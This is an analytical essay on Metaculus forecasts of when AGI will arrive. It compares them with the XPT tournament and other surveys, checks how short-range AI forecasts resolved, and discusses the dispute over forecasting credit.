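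Many readers took the dates as forecasts of AGI anyway. One report said that Metaculus forecasters expected AI "better than humans at all relevant tasks" in 2042. When a reader objected that the question's conditions didn't require anything like that, the author replied that this was what "AGI" meant. The best defence of reading the dates this way is that a forecasting question needs some objective test, and a system that passed this one would be hugely important whatever people called it.

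The XPT gives some evidence of how much the two readings differed. Its superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a 50% chance that a system would meet the XPT's list of conditions by 2060. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The comparison is rough, because more people answered the survey and nobody paid them for accuracy, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

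Traders in Manifold's play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that it would be absurd to call the system that settles the strong question "AGI". Very few people had traded in it, so the exact figure means little.

### A change of mind or a change of crowd

About 60 people joined the weak question within days in April 2022, after a lot of publicity. One commenter suspected that the date fell because of hype about the new papers and the panic that followed on LessWrong. The commenter admitted to not knowing whether the newcomers had thought carefully about the results or were following the crowd on an emotional subject with no money at stake.

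An influx of newcomers would matter less on a market where people bet real money, because earlier traders could profit by correcting a price that newcomers had pushed too far. On Metaculus, an earlier forecaster who disagrees with the newcomers has little to gain by returning, and a forecast that isn't updated counts for less and less.

However, the publicity was about real results. PaLM was a much better language model than its predecessors, and people who join a question because of important news may well know more than those who last looked at it a year earlier. If excitement alone had made the dates earlier, they should have moved back once it faded, but neither had moved all the way back by the end of October. The crowd's opinion had therefore changed fairly durably, though it could still have been wrong.

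### Whether the dates contradicted each other

The weak and strong dates were about 12 years apart on 31 October 2022. A third question, Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), is about the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Its median was much shorter than that gap. Since a superintelligence should be able to do everything on the strong list, several people concluded that the forecasts were inconsistent.

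| Time of reading | Weak date | Strong date | Difference | Median wait from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably around the turn of 2023 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years | about 10 months |
| Probably 2023 or early 2024 | April 2026 | January 2031 | 57 months | 26 months |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 months | 33 months |

The different conditions explain why the strong date was later than the weak one, since a system that can chat and play Atari games may well come years before a robot that can assemble a model car. They don't explain how superintelligence could come before strong AGI. Perhaps a superintelligence could exist for a while before anyone gave it a robot body and a model kit, but ten years seems far too long. The third question may also have used a different definition of weak AGI, though one person who compared the questions couldn't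 tell whether it did.

A better defence is that the median wait between two events need not equal the difference between their median dates. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely. In the first, weak AGI arrives in 2026 and superintelligence in 2027; in the second, they arrive in 2028 and 2040; in the third, they arrive in 2050 and 2051. The median dates are 2028 and 2040, twelve years apart, but the median wait is one year, because that is the wait in two of the three scenarios.

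Something less contrived probably happened with the 2025 figures. Metaculus gave quartiles of about 9 and 135 months for the wait, so forecasters put a quarter of their probability on waits of more than 11 years. These long waits make the median date of superintelligence later. If the wait doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives, and the weak date was about as uncertain as in mid-2026, a rough calculation puts the median for superintelligence in 2033 or 2034, which fits the strong date of June 2033 quite well.

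For the earliest figures, the same calculation accounts for only perhaps three or four of the 11 years, with a median wait of 10 months and a similar relative spread. The rest probably came from different people forecasting on different questions, or from people who updated one forecast and forgot the others. Even in October 2025, the third question had 332 forecasters, while the other two had about 1,700 and 1,800. So it would be a mistake to read the three numbers from around the turn of 2023 as a single community's view of how AI would develop.

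### What the XPT forecasters expected

The XPT is the closest comparison with Metaculus because its participants forecast a very similar question. Its question's conditions were roughly the strong list, with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car.

| Forecasters | Conditions | Median on 31 October 2022 | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | weak list | 2028 | |
| Metaculus users | strong list | 2040 | |
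| XPT experts (23–24) | XPT list | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| XPT superforecasters (32–34) | XPT list | 2060 | 2035–2120 |

The XPT list is almost certainly harder than the weak list and easier than the strong one, so Metaculus users would probably have given it a date between 2028 and 2040. That is at least 20 years before the superforecasters' date and at least six years before the experts'. The conditions can't explain the disagreement, because replacing the strong list's model car with a video game should have made the XPT dates earlier.

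The people were certainly different. Only nine of the experts who answered specialised in AI, although the median for those nine was also 2046. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion under it, about 42% of the experts in the tournament had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in the effective altruism movement worry about AI. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

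The incentives also differed, because nobody can score a forecast for 2060 any time soon. The XPT's organisers instead paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting what other participants would forecast. On Metaculus, people could enter a curve and leave. Few XPT participants changed their minds, although the tournament's debates should have been an advantage. Some later complained that others' notes were hasty and hard to read, and that replies took a week or more.

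XPT teams also knew about the Metaculus dates. One team noted that the weak date had moved six years closer that year and took this, along with Gato, as a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. It suggested deferring somewhat to Metaculus because of the site's solid record. But the team also acknowledged in its notes that the XPT list was easier than the one behind Metaculus' "AGI" date, then 2043, and argued that Metaculus users underestimated how hard it would be for one system to do several such tasks. Another team cited a claim that Metaculus was too optimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters therefore gave their late date knowing what Metaculus users thought, and the XPT dates were not fully independent of the Metaculus ones.

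Other forecasts from 2022 were just as far apart. In that year's AI Impacts survey, which had a 17% response rate, 738 machine learning researchers gave a median date of 2059 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In August, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, moved her median date for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution from 2050 to 2040.

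### How the XPT's short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, some of the XPT's forecasts about AI could be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
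| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters badly. The Olympiad result was not a fluke. The 2025 systems all failed on the hardest problem, but a year later several systems got perfect scores, according to *hurtling through 2026*, a post on the EA Forum.

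This makes the superforecasters' 2060 look much too late. It doesn't show that the Metaculus dates were right, because AGI could arrive well before 2060 but still decades after 2028. The four outcomes also depend largely on rapid progress in language models, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests.

The superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts across all 38 XPT questions that had resolved, including those on climate and weapons. Both groups had expected too much progress in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so identifying the most accurate forecasters wouldn't have settled the argument about AI.

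A more direct test comes in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by then that AGI exists.

### Whether Metaculus deserved deference

Metaculus's record on short-range AI questions is mediocre. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. About 70% of the forecasts beat a know-nothing forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the possible range. On a scale where the know-nothing forecast scores zero and higher is better, the average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's questions with numerical answers. The scores were this low even though the tournament offered prize money, which the AGI questions did not.

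Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, perhaps slightly, economic indicators. If the same biases applied to the AGI questions, the dates were probably too late for the conditions as written, which consist largely of benchmarks, but could still have been too early for AI that transforms the economy. However, Prieto doubted that some of the non-benchmark indicators had much to do with AI progress. One measured supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

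Forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. That's mildly encouraging, but the strong date was 18 years ahead. In an argument on the EA Forum, probably around the start of 2023, one critic said that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such periods, especially for something with no base rate, and compared them to fortune-telling. Another user replied that on topics they knew little about, they would still trust Metaculus over Twitter or a newspaper column. The critic answered that if all of these were noise, none was better than the others.

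I think "noise" is too strong, because some people did anticipate the progress of language models years ahead. But the reply only supports using Metaculus as a default for people who have nothing better. Epoch AI's staff took a middle position. When they divided their trust among five judgement-based forecasts, they gave Metaculus 23%, compared with 8% for the AI Impacts survey and 40% for Samotsvety, a small team chosen for its forecasting record.

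The fall in the dates also started a dispute about credit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long expected AGI sooner than most people, criticised Metaculus on Twitter for updating so much on Gato. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, compared this to the behaviour of a pundit who always warns of a recession and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that people should earn prestige as forecasters by making many unambiguous forecasts with probabilities.

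Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, thought the criticism of Metaculus was fair. In his view, Gato only combined components that had already been published, so the community should have updated its forecast sooner. He expected to beat the typical Metaculus forecast on AGI, but agreed that outsiders should defer to Metaculus rather than to him or Yudkowsky, since neither had much of a track record.

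Yudkowsky's defenders could point to his public statement in December 2021, before the Metaculus dates fell, that AGI would probably come well before 2050. One defender conceded that, without a full probability distribution, the statement justified only a small update. Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky could have entered a distribution on Metaculus by dragging a few sliders.

The community's change of mind couldn't show that Yudkowsky was right, because only the arrival of AGI can do that. Even then, he would deserve limited credit for saying "well before 2050". Suppose he meant an 80% chance by 2050, and the community gave 45% before changing its forecast. If AGI arrived by 2050, the result would favour his forecast over the community's by less than two to one.
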